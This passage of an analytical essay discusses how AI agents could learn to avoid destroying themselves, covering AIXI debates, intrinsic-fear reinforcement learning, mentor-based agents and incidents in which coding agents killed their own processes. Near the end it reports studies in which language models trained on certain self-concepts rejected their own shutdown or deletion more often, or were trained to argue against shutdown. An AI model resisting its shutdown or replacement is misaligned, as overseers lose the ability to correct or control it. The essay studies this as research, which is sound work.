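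Xia's most drastic proposal is to start AIXI in a simulated hell before giving it a body, so that it expects to return there if the body is destroyed. Rob replies that this false belief would distort AIXI's other beliefs unpredictably. If AIXI investigates, it may learn that people put it in the simulation and that their doing so had nothing to do with anvils. If it is too afraid of hell to investigate, the fear may also keep it from taking harmless actions, much as a dogmatic prior does.

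### Pain

A pain sensor does not depend on a trainer's attention. Hutter has argued that AIXI's Cartesian view need not be fatal, since people historically believed in immaterial souls and mostly got along fine. Commenters on Wyeth's proposal objected that those people also felt pain, which gave them a strong reason to protect their bodies.

One commenter described what can happen to people who cannot feel pain. They may poke themselves in the eye to amuse others and go blind, or jump off a roof to impress friends and die. Some walk too long without noticing the sores on their feet, which become so infected that surgeons have to amputate.

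These examples are anecdotes, but they suggest that pain can protect people in two ways. The walker may have known that infected wounds are dangerous but not noticed this one, so pain would have alerted them to it. The person on the roof presumably knew that falls can kill, and had seen other people avoid them. Earlier painful falls might have led that person to give this knowledge more weight when deciding what to do.

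Wyeth agreed that including something like pain seems wise. Whoever builds a physical AIXI has to specify its rewards anyway, and can connect damage sensors to those rewards without explaining to AIXI what its body is. AIXI could receive the signals long before it understood them, and learn to avoid whatever causes them. Without pain, he thought, engineers would have to protect AIXI until it knew enough to look after its hardware. He thought a sufficiently intelligent and single-minded agent would not injure itself after that in the way the commenter described.

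Pain warns only of dangers that hurt before they kill. Pressure sensors would warn a robot that a hydraulic press was closing on it, but not that a power surge was about to destroy its processor. Pain is also a limited penalty, so a robot that has learned only how much a fall hurts may accept the pain for a large enough reward. It still has to infer that a longer fall would end all its rewards.

### Near misses and learned fear

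An agent can learn from a near miss only if it has some idea of what it narrowly avoided. A robot that stops ten centimetres from the edge of a shaft is unharmed. It may decide to brake earlier next time if it already believes the shaft is deep, but it can't learn the depth from stopping at the edge.

Milder accidents can help an agent predict what would destroy it. A robot that has fallen from 10, 20 and 40 centimetres, with worse damage each time, has reason to think that a fall of 10 metres would destroy it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* gives the example of someone who becomes more careful about food after a serious but non-fatal case of food poisoning, and leaves this kind of learning to future work. Learning from milder accidents fails for dangers with no mild form, such as the untried lever in the two-lever example.

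*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes training programs to recognise when a disaster is close. The aim was to stop a common learning program, the deep Q-network, from repeating past disasters. This program uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action and usually learns from a store of recent experiences. Once it learns to avoid a catastrophe, examples of that catastrophe disappear from the store, and the program may make the same mistake again.

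Lipton and colleagues demonstrate this with a toy problem called Adventure Seeker. A player earns more reward the higher they stand on a hill, but falls off if they go too far. The ordinary program quickly learns to stop in time. With further training, it goes back to walking uphill wherever it is and dies again.

Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network:

1. After each catastrophe, the program labels the last few states before it as dangerous and the earlier states of that episode as safe.
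2. The second network trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states. It learns to estimate $F(s)$, the probability that state $s$ will lead to a catastrophe within a few steps.
3. The program subtracts a penalty from its usual learning target, which becomes $r + \gamma V(s') - \lambda F(s')$ for a step to state $s'$ that does not end the episode. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the fear.

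The program keeps its dangerous examples permanently, which is practical because catastrophes are rare. In Adventure Seeker, every program with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs.

The fear radius, the number of steps labelled as dangerous, has to be large enough to give a program time to avoid failure. Lipton and colleagues first tried a short radius in Cart-Pole, where a program balances a pole on a moving cart. Some programs survived for millions of steps, but others kept failing because they detected danger only in the last five steps, when the pole was already certain to fall. The researchers settled on a radius of 20 steps.

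In the three Atari games they tried, Lipton and colleagues counted each lost life as a catastrophe. The fearful programs earned more reward than the ordinary one in all three. They also died less often in Asteroids, but about as often in Seaquest, where the reward for risky play may have outweighed the fear.

Fear could also make an agent too timid. Lipton and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in a dangerous state at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time, an accurate fear model lowers the average reward by at most $\lambda\varepsilon$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the reduction is at most 0.01. The guarantee is much weaker for a mountain rescue robot whose work puts it in dangerous states half the time, because with the same $\lambda$, fear could lower its average reward by up to 0.25.

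The intrinsic fear method needs recorded catastrophes. When the character in the game dies, the program keeps running and can label the states that came before the death. A single-lifetime learner could use the method only if it received recordings of other agents' last moments, and it would then have to judge whether those agents were like itself.

*Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) draws on the biology of fear, especially social fear. It describes how an agent can estimate how afraid it should be by recalling earlier interactions. For fatal dangers, these would have to be encounters the agent survived or deaths it observed.

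### Learning from other people

Bensinger has never taken certain hallucinogens, but he can predict how they would affect him by studying their effects on mice and other people. He can do this because he considers himself one mind among many. Learning from another person's death requires the same inference from others to oneself.

A robot that sees a press crush other robots can't tell from that alone whether it is an exception, but it can learn how similar it is to them from tests it survives. It might find that it slows down near magnets and in the cold, as they do. Suppose robots of the same kind always match on these tests, while a robot of a different kind would match on each one only half the time. Ten matches would then multiply the odds that the robot is the same kind as the others by $2^{10}$, or 1,024, so a robot that began with even odds would be 99.9% sure that it is.

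These tests cannot rule out exemptions from fatal events, so the robot still needs a prior that penalises such exemptions. But with that prior, it can learn much of what it needs without anyone dying.

A warning can tell an agent about dangers it has never seen, but whether the warning applies also depends on how similar the agent is to those it was written for. A notice about deep water was probably written for people, so a robot has to work out whether water would destroy it too. The robot must also trust whoever wrote the notice. If the robot obeys a false warning, it may never learn that the warning was false, just as AIXI never revises its beliefs about a cliff it avoids.

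Parents make this inference for their young children. Cohen and colleagues describe parents as trying to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that the child may break an arm but not its neck. By the time supervision ends, the child's beliefs should be accurate enough that it never considers a fatal danger worth investigating. They suggest that artificial agents may need a theory of "parenting" too.

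A learner can also draw the wrong lesson from supervision. If a parent catches a child at the bottom of every fall without the child noticing, the child has evidence that falling is harmless. AIXI in Bensinger's example makes a different mistake, learning that the edge is safe when its trainers are away, but both would be in danger once left alone.

### The Mentee agent

Cohen and colleagues proved that an agent that explores enough to act well in every world eventually destroys or incapacitates itself. In response, they designed an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. At each step, Mentee either takes the action that seems best given its current beliefs or lets the mentor act.

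Mentee keeps separate beliefs about the world and about the mentor's policy. It calculates its expected information gain, which is how much it expects these beliefs to change if the mentor acts for the next $m$ steps. It then defers to the mentor with probability

$$\beta = \frac{A_1}{1\cdot 2} + \frac{A_2}{2\cdot 3} + \frac{A_3}{3\cdot 4} + \dots$$

At each step, Mentee estimates the gain from $m$ steps of mentoring. To find $A_m$, it takes the estimates from the last $m$ steps, multiplies each by $\eta/m$, caps each result at 1 and averages them. The parameter $\eta$ controls how readily Mentee defers to the mentor in order to learn. Each $A_m$ is at most 1 and the weights $1/2$, $1/6$, $1/12$ and so on add up to 1, so $\beta$ is never more than 1. Including past estimates keeps the probability of deferring up long enough to give the mentor a chance to finish a long demonstration.

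Mentee defers less as it learns. For example, on a machine with two buttons and unknown payouts, the expected gain from pressing a button again after $n$ presses is roughly proportional to $1/n$.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of Mentee deferring to its mentor tends to zero and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor, who need not be an expert. The proof assumes that Mentee's hypotheses include the true world and the mentor's true policy, and that Mentee does not plan further and further ahead as it ages. Mentee's prior contains only a finite amount of uncertainty, so it cannot keep deferring with substantial probability forever, because that would give it infinite information. It therefore comes to predict the results of the mentor's policy accurately, and would notice if its own policy were doing worse.

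The guarantee does not ensure that Mentee will survive. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee may generalise badly and destroy itself on a step when it is not exploring. Like asymptotic optimality, the guarantee measures only how well Mentee does from its present position, so Mentee would still satisfy it after destroying itself.

In the grid experiment described earlier, the mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred on about 6.7% of steps and earned more than its mentor.

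Mentee's prior already included the possibility of traps. It gave each cell a 25% chance of being a trap, close to the true figure of 20%, and the same chance of being empty, containing a wall or containing a source of reward. The agents that explored for themselves started with the same beliefs about the grid. Mentee's beliefs about the mentor are also independent of its beliefs about the world, so when the mentor avoids a cell, Mentee does not raise its estimate that the cell is a trap. The mentor helps by leading Mentee safely to sources of reward.

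A mentor could instead watch the agent and block dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues consider this better if the mentor can recognise every danger in time. In a complicated world, however, a mentor might never take some fatal sequence of actions because it is complex and unfamiliar, and might not recognise the danger when the agent begins it.

### Delegating to an advisor

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) treats an advisor's choices as evidence about danger. At each step, the agent can act itself or delegate to the advisor and see what the advisor does. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes both a world and how the advisor would act in it.

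The advisor must never enter a trap, and in every state it must have more than some minimum probability $\epsilon$ of taking an action that is best in the long run, but it may otherwise act poorly. The agent uses a form of Thompson sampling, so it regularly draws a hypothesis at random and starts to follow the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis the agent hasn't ruled out. If so, the action can't lead into a trap as long as one of those hypotheses is true. Otherwise, the agent lets the advisor choose the action.

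This solves problems like Hutter's HeavenHell, in which the agent cannot tell which of two actions leads to a trap. In either world, the advisor takes only the safe action, so neither action is acceptable under both hypotheses and the agent delegates. After observing the advisor's choice once, the agent knows which action is safe and can take it from then on, without ever seeing the trap.

Kosoy proves bounds on the agent's average loss per step and on the typical number of times it delegates to its advisor. If $1/(1-\gamma)$ measures how many steps ahead the agent plans, then planning 10,000 times further ahead cuts the bound on loss to a tenth and raises the bound on delegations only tenfold. The agent can also come to outperform its advisor.

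The theorem covers only worlds with finitely many states and a finite list of $N$ hypotheses that includes the true one. The bound on the average loss is at least proportional to $N^{3/2}(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$. For 100 hypotheses, $N^{3/2}$ is 1,000, so if the other constants are about 1, the agent has to plan about a trillion steps ahead before the bound is informative. The agent discards hypotheses that have become very unlikely. This keeps it from delegating forever, but leaves a small chance that it discards the true hypothesis and enters a trap.

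### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Plaut and colleagues rely on similarity between situations instead of a list of possible worlds. In their 2024 model, the agent's payoff at each step is its probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its payoffs. The agent never observes these probabilities and gets feedback only by asking a mentor what to do.

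They assume that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one, which they call local generalisation. If $\mu(x,a)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe after action $a$ in situation $x$, and $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action there, then

$$\left|\mu(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu(x,\pi^m(x'))\right| \le L\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

for some fixed number $L$. Applying the advice for $x'$ in situation $x$ therefore adds a risk of at most $L$ times the distance between them.

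This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help on a shrinking fraction of steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. Their proof divides the possible situations into so many small sections, each with its own correct action, that the agent cannot ask about most of them.

With $L = 1$, 100 sections and 10,000 steps, a wrong guess adds only a 0.25% risk of catastrophe on average. But an agent that never asked for help would guess wrong about half the time, or about 5,000 times, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe would be less than one in 100,000.

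The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. It runs an ordinary learning algorithm for that class, which proposes an action at each step. The agent takes the action if the mentor has recommended it in a similar situation, and otherwise asks the mentor. The learning algorithm limits how often the agent is wrong, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits how dangerous each mistake can be. As the planned run gets longer, the added risk of catastrophe over the whole run and the fraction of steps on which the agent asks both approach zero.

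*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this result to an agent that must also earn reward during a single run without resets. An agent can earn less than its mentor because it reaches worse states or because it acts worse in the states it visits. The proof bounds the loss from reaching worse states by treating a drift into states the mentor would not have reached as a kind of catastrophe. The comparison starts the agent and the mentor from the same state, so an agent that dies early falls behind by all the reward the mentor goes on to earn. Mentee's guarantee does not penalize early death in this way.

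The bound on the number of questions in a run of $T$ steps grows roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The table shows this growth with all other factors set to 1.

| Dimensions | Share of steps with a question, in a million steps | Length of run at which the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | $10^4$ steps |
| 3 | 18% | $10^8$ steps |
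| 10 | 53% | $10^{22}$ steps |
| 100 | 93% | $10^{202}$ steps |

A robot with a camera needs far more than 100 numbers to describe what it sees, so it would have to find a much simpler description. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* suggests that initial data could reduce the number of questions considerably. The agent also has to measure perfectly how unfamiliar a situation is, which no existing method can do reliably. It might treat a deadly mushroom as familiar because it looks almost exactly like an edible one.

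All these agents learn about danger from a mentor who has never died either. If the mentor is careless, Plaut and colleagues' guarantee means only that the agent will be nearly as safe as that careless mentor. They suggest that it may be better not to use AI for a high-stakes task if no safe mentor exists.

### Inherited fears

A newborn animal may avoid some dangers before it has experienced them or had an adult to copy. If natural selection produced this avoidance, the animal's lineage in effect learned from the deaths of its members.

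Suppose that 1% of a population inherits a fear of cliffs. Falls kill 5% of the others before they can breed, and the two groups are otherwise alike. Each generation, the ratio of fearful to fearless animals grows by a factor of $1/0.95$, so the two groups are equally large after about 90 generations.

The arithmetic matches Bayes' rule, which also multiplies each share by a measure of success and then rescales. But the result is the opposite of that for a single surviving robot, which becomes less wary with every dangerous step. In a lineage, deaths change which animals remain to pass on their fears, so an animal born into it starts life with something like a prior that earlier deaths have corrected. Its capacity for pain may have the same origin.

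Selection favours fears that help animals reproduce, whether or not those fears are accurate. If animals that feared cliffs raised 5% fewer young because they missed the food that grows on ledges, the fear would not spread, although the cliffs would be just as deadly. A danger that kills only after the breeding years has less effect on what the next generation inherits, and a danger that has just appeared has not yet had any effect. A danger that kills every member of a lineage at once ends that lineage, so no lineage can have learned to fear it from an earlier occurrence.

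## Whether the argument matters for trained AI systems

A lineage of animals needs many generations to adapt to a danger that kills its members, but a robot's developers can read the log of a destroyed machine and send a correction to every other machine the same day. Developers also train today's language models on a vast amount of human writing about accidents. Both facts are good reasons to doubt that the argument about learning from death matters much in practice.

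### Copies, backups and logs

For most software, the end of a running program is routine. *Wactorz* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes the code for small agents. If an agent's code keeps producing errors, the system sends the code and the error report back to the model, which repairs the code. If an agent crashes, a supervisor program restarts it from its saved state. After several crashes in a row, the supervisor waits longer before each restart, up to an hour, because the cause is often a temporary outage elsewhere. The agent doesn't have to learn anything, because the supervisor and the language model keep running after it crashes.

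How much copies help depends on how fast a danger destroys them compared with how fast the developers react. Suppose 1,000 robots each make ten trips a day, and the developers need three days to diagnose a new danger and send out a correction. If the danger destroys a robot on 0.1% of trips, the developers lose about 30 robots before the correction arrives. At 20% of trips, about one robot is left.

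Having copies can also keep an agent from seeing how much the last one matters. In the comments on Bensinger's essay, lmm asked why itaibn0's AIXI agent, spread over many machines, would care about losing them. The agent might discover that destroying a building in New York blacks out its view of New York and stops it from acting there. But it would then have to infer from "I will receive blank input from this location" that "my goals are less likely to be fulfilled". In lmm's view, it also couldn't distinguish its own machines from an ally that happened to help it.

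itaibn0 replied that if losing machines did not set back the agent's goals, no sensible agent would mind losing them. The agent would also have fine control over its own machines, which it lacks over most allies. If an ally always told it the truth and did whatever it asked, the agent should value that ally as much as a part of itself.

This reply works best when every machine contributes to the reward. If ten machines each earn 0.1 per step, the agent sees its reward fall from 1.0 to 0.9 to 0.8 as it loses them, and can easily extrapolate to zero. But if the machines guard a warehouse and one is enough for the job, the reward stays at 1.0 through nine losses, and an agent that simply extrapolates will expect the tenth to be harmless too. To predict that the tenth loss will end the reward, the agent needs a model of how the machines earn it.

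### What has only one lifetime

Different parts of an AI system can end at different times. A language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, hold what the model has learned. Many sessions can run on copies of the same weights at once, each with its own record of the current task.

| What ends | What usually remains | Who can use the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| One session | The weights, logs and saved files | Developers, and later sessions that read the files |
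| Every copy of a set of weights | Logs and training data | Developers of the next model |
| A robot's body | Software stored elsewhere | The same software in a new body, if a record of the accident survives |
| A deployment that can happen only once | Possibly everything except the opportunity | People with a different but similar task |

Even a session has no single obvious end. *Quine* (2026) describes language model agents that run as ordinary operating system processes. When an agent's record of its task grows too long, the agent can save its progress and restart itself with an empty record. It remains the same process, with the same identification number. Whether the agent has survived depends on whether the process or the record matters, but learning depends on what information the agent saved.

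Logs and backups don't help when a deployment can happen only once. If a space agency can afford only one probe and it crashes into a planet, the engineers and their software survive, and the engineers may work out exactly why it crashed, but they have no second probe to apply the lesson to.

For most of today's software, then, something other than the destroyed copy can also learn from its destruction. The objection from copies succeeds wherever losses are tolerable, leave a record and happen slowly enough for somebody to respond.

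### What language models know about their own end

A language model can explain that water ruins electronics and that erasing a disk destroys the programs stored on it, because it learned these facts from people who had experienced such losses, without experiencing them itself. The argument about learning from death does not rule out knowledge gained from others, and a model trained on human writing has far more of that knowledge than a newly started AIXI. One can reasonably object that such training supplies most of the good prior that an agent needs.

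But general knowledge protects an agent only if it recognises when that knowledge applies. To predict that erasing a disk would destroy it, a model must know what erasing does, that its own program is on that disk, and whether another copy exists.

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, tested how a model's choices depend on what it takes itself to be. They trained five openly available models on short question-and-answer dialogues, 1,200 for each of five definitions of "I". One definition identified the model with its weights and stated that it ends when those weights no longer exist anywhere. Another identified it with the running process, which ends even if somebody saves and replays the session. Hao and Ho filtered out any dialogue that expressed a preference, a value judgement or an intention.

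They then described a maintainer who proposed to end one of these things permanently, and asked each model 64 times whether it approved. In a second test, the maintainer proposed to shut the model down, delete its parameters and hand its work to either an identical or an unrelated system. The table gives averages over the five models.

| What the model learned that it is | Change in rejecting the end of that thing (percentage points) | Approves an identical replacement | Approves an unrelated replacement |
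|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | – | 47% | 58% |
| Its weights | +45 | 74% | 18% |
| Its running process | +52 | 11% | 5% |
| Its model family | +27 | 74% | 28% |
| Its goal | +8 | 95% | 52% |
| Its preferences | +24 | 84% | 13% |

Models that identified with their weights objected much more often to proposals to delete every copy of them, but usually accepted a shutdown if the same weights kept running elsewhere. They had learned only what they were and when they would end, and they used this to make decisions that their training did not cover. This supports the objection because it suggests that language models can apply a statement about themselves to a new case.

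The study also shows that training can easily change such a self-description. Before the added training, the models identified an identical system as themselves in fewer than 1% of answers. Afterwards, the models that identified with their weights, goal or preferences did so in 70% to 83% of answers. A false self-description might affect a model's choices as readily as a true one. For example, if ten copies each accept a shutdown because they believe the other nine will continue, all ten may be shut down.

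Hao and Ho caution that they trained each variant only once and measured stated choices, not actions. More importantly for the argument about death, their scenarios stated what each operation would end, so the models didn't have to work out that an operation would destroy them.

Other experiments on shutdown mostly measure how models talk about it. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) tested twelve models, with ten trials under each of three prompts, and scored their replies for protests, emotional appeals and attempts to negotiate. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) trained models to argue against shutdown by pointing to losses such as unfinished work. Another model then questioned them for up to eight turns in each of 36 scenarios, and a judge scored the conversations from 1 to 10. One version of the training, which used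 rewritten answers, produced the strongest self-preservation.

A model can learn to protest against shutdown without being able to recognise a command that would cause one, and a model that accepts shutdown calmly may predict it very well. Scores that measure how a model reacts to shutdown are therefore weak evidence of whether it can predict its own.

### Agents that ended their own process

Accidents during other experiments are more direct evidence. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build software to analyse videos of fruit flies. In two trials, Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, ended its own session.

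In one of them, the agent had started a program called fly_pipeline in the background. To replace it with a faster version, the agent told the operating system to kill every process whose command line contained that name. The researchers had put the agent's full instructions on the command line that started it, and those instructions mentioned fly_pipeline, so the agent's own process matched too.

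The command also filtered the search tool out of the results, a common safeguard because a search through the list of processes can find itself. The agent took no similar precaution against matching its own process.

The agent may not have known that its instructions were part of its process's description. If so, it understood what the kill command does in general but lacked a fact about its own situation. It could have learned that fact safely by printing the list of matching processes before killing them.

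*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) reports a similar case from more than 35 trials of agents doing machine learning research. Claude Code, this time running Opus 4.5, noticed duplicate Python processes and tried to clean them up. Its first command mistakenly used usernames instead of process numbers. Its second killed every Python process on the machine, including the agent.

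These errors don't prove that the agents were especially bad at judging themselves. When the same research run resumed, the agent failed to recognise that a different process, which was training a model, had crashed. The training log stopped changing at 12:57 pm. The agent checked the log at least six times that evening and noticed that the time was stuck, but decided that the computer was probably delaying its output. An agent that misjudges other processes may simply misjudge its own in the same way.

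In the fruit fly study, Claude Code attempted each of nine tasks three times, so two self-terminations are about 7% of its 27 attempts. Two cases are too few for a reliable rate, and neither study set out to measure one. Well-documented cases of agents deleting their own working environment are harder to find. There seems to be no controlled experiment on how often agents notice in time that a command would terminate them.

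In both studies, the researchers worked out what had happened from the logs, as we would expect from the objection from copies. Garikaparthi and colleagues recommend letting agents see and stop only the processes they started. An agent restricted in this way couldn't make this particular mistake, so it wouldn't need to foresee it.

### Watching oneself act

Hutter thinks the anvil problem will not matter in practice, according to Wyeth's summary of his view in a comment on Bensinger's essay. Hutter expects an agent to learn about its own hardware by watching itself through its camera. A person who writes on paper can see the pen, the hand and the words. AIXI would likewise see the effects of its actions and build a model of the machine that produces them. Wyeth added that the model might leave out the part that produces and stores the choices.

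Destroying the computer that controls AIXI's actions would end the agent. AIXI may still learn to protect that computer as a useful object, as dankane argued about the computer called BRAIN, but only if AIXI observes how its actions depend on the computer. An agent that has watched its arms for years may know nothing about the computer in the basement that controls them.

A coding agent can see itself in a list of running processes, much as a robot can see itself in a mirror. The agent in the fruit fly study appeared in that list, but it passed the matches directly to the kill command without reading them. Hutter's view is plausible for an agent that observes itself often and carefully, but less plausible for one that can act on itself before it looks.

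A commenter called V_V gave a stronger version of Hutter's comparison with people who believed in immaterial souls. V_V argued that religious people behave as though death were bad, whatever they say about an afterlife. They wear helmets near falling objects, go to hospital when they are ill and spend a lot of money and effort on staying alive. A religious ban on suicide would not require all of this.

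Gunnar Zarncke answered that people's caution comes from physical, psychological and social pressures that evolution favoured, and that AIXI would need comparable training. Bensinger had noted that some people who believe in souls accept that partial brain damage impairs the mind, but expect total destruction to free it. Evidently, people can know what partial damage does and still draw the wrong conclusion about total damage. Such people are mostly safe because their caution doesn't depend on getting that conclusion right.

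Language models resemble these people more than they resemble AIXI. Human writing describes the precautions careful people take as well as their theories about death, and a model can learn to copy the precautions. Most of these precautions protect human bodies, so they will suit a factory robot better than a program on a rented server.

### How much self-destruction is acceptable

Peterdjones, another commenter, accepted that nobody can perfectly prevent AIXI from dropping an anvil on its head, but didn't see why perfect prevention was necessary. Peterdjones argued that the probability of a hostile superintelligence has to be as close to zero as possible because it would threaten everyone, while a suicidally foolish AIXI would only waste money. People take risks that they could reduce at some cost, and Peterdjones thought designers could likewise aim for an "actuarial optimum".

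Suppose that a robot costs 1,000 units to replace and has a 1% chance of destruction on each trip. Spending $s$ units per trip on precautions divides that risk by $1+s$. The total cost per trip is then

$$s + \frac{10}{1+s},$$

which is lowest when $s$ is about 2.2. At that point the owner pays about 5.3 units per trip instead of 10 and loses one robot in about 316 trips. Preventing more losses would cost more than the robots are worth.

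Zero risk of self-destruction would be the wrong target even if precautions had no drawbacks. V_V pointed out that people would want an AI to be capable of destroying itself for a good cause, for instance by steering its spaceship into an asteroid heading for Earth.

Bensinger replied that a foolish AIXI would waste time and intellectual effort as well as money, and that people should care whether an AI's mistakes come from ignorance or from a biased prior, not just how often it makes them. He also expected that an AI that depends on people to point out dangers would have trouble outperforming those people. Peterdjones couldn't see why safety training should limit an AI's intelligence.

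The cause of an error matters even to an owner who cares only about cost. Suppose two kinds of robot are each lost on 1% of trips through a warehouse. One kind has accidents at random. The other is destroyed whenever it meets a hydraulic press, because it cannot predict that the press would harm it, and it meets one on 1% of trips. If the owner moves both kinds to a factory where robots meet a press on half of their trips, the first kind is still lost on 1% of trips, but the second is now lost on 50%, which the owner could not have predicted from the warehouse loss rate alone.

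Shared causes also make losses happen together. If 1,000 robots each have an independent 1% chance of destruction on a given day, the owner will lose about ten that day, and almost certainly never all of them at once. If they all run the same software and share one mistake, the average loss may still be ten robots a day, but it would come from a 1% chance each day of losing the whole fleet.

Peterdjones is right that some rate of self-destruction is acceptable. For cheap robots in a familiar building, the measured rate may be all the owner needs to know. If conditions change, or if one mistake could destroy every copy, the owner also needs to know what causes the robots to destroy themselves.

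### New dangers and learning after deployment

Human writing covers dangers that somebody survived, witnessed or worked out in advance. A model trained on it can also predict many new dangers. For example, it can use what people have written about pressure and heat to predict what would happen to a delivery robot dropped into Jupiter, although nobody has tried this. The argument still applies to dangers that work in a way nobody has understood or recorded. A model could not learn to predict such a danger from human writing, and it could not learn from logs either if the danger destroyed every copy before anyone could respond.

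The argument also matters more for systems that keep learning after deployment. Meinert and colleagues observe that developers usually train a deep-learning system first and then deploy it with fixed weights. Such a system can use what it has seen earlier in a session, but its losses can affect the weights only when developers train a new version, so the developers are the ones who learn over many lifetimes.

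A system that updates its own weights while in use is closer to a single-lifetime learner. New learning can damage older abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, and the system might lose the caution it learned from human writing. An agent that avoids a danger also gets few reminders of it, which is why the program in Adventure Seeker repeated its fatal mistake. Meinert and colleagues know of no published evaluation in which one agent shows all ten properties they want from a continual learner. Researchers therefore still know little about how well inherited caution would last through a long deployment.

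Copying what such systems learn could make the problem worse. Suppose 10,000 robots start by assigning odds of 1,000 to 1 that a ramp has a 5% chance of destroying them at each crossing rather than no chance. Their orders send them across anyway. If the ramp is dangerous, about ten robots survive 135 crossings, and each survivor then assigns roughly even odds that the ramp is safe. If the developers build the next version only from the survivors' memories, every new robot will start with those even odds. To avoid this, the developers would also have to count the roughly 9,990 robots that were destroyed.
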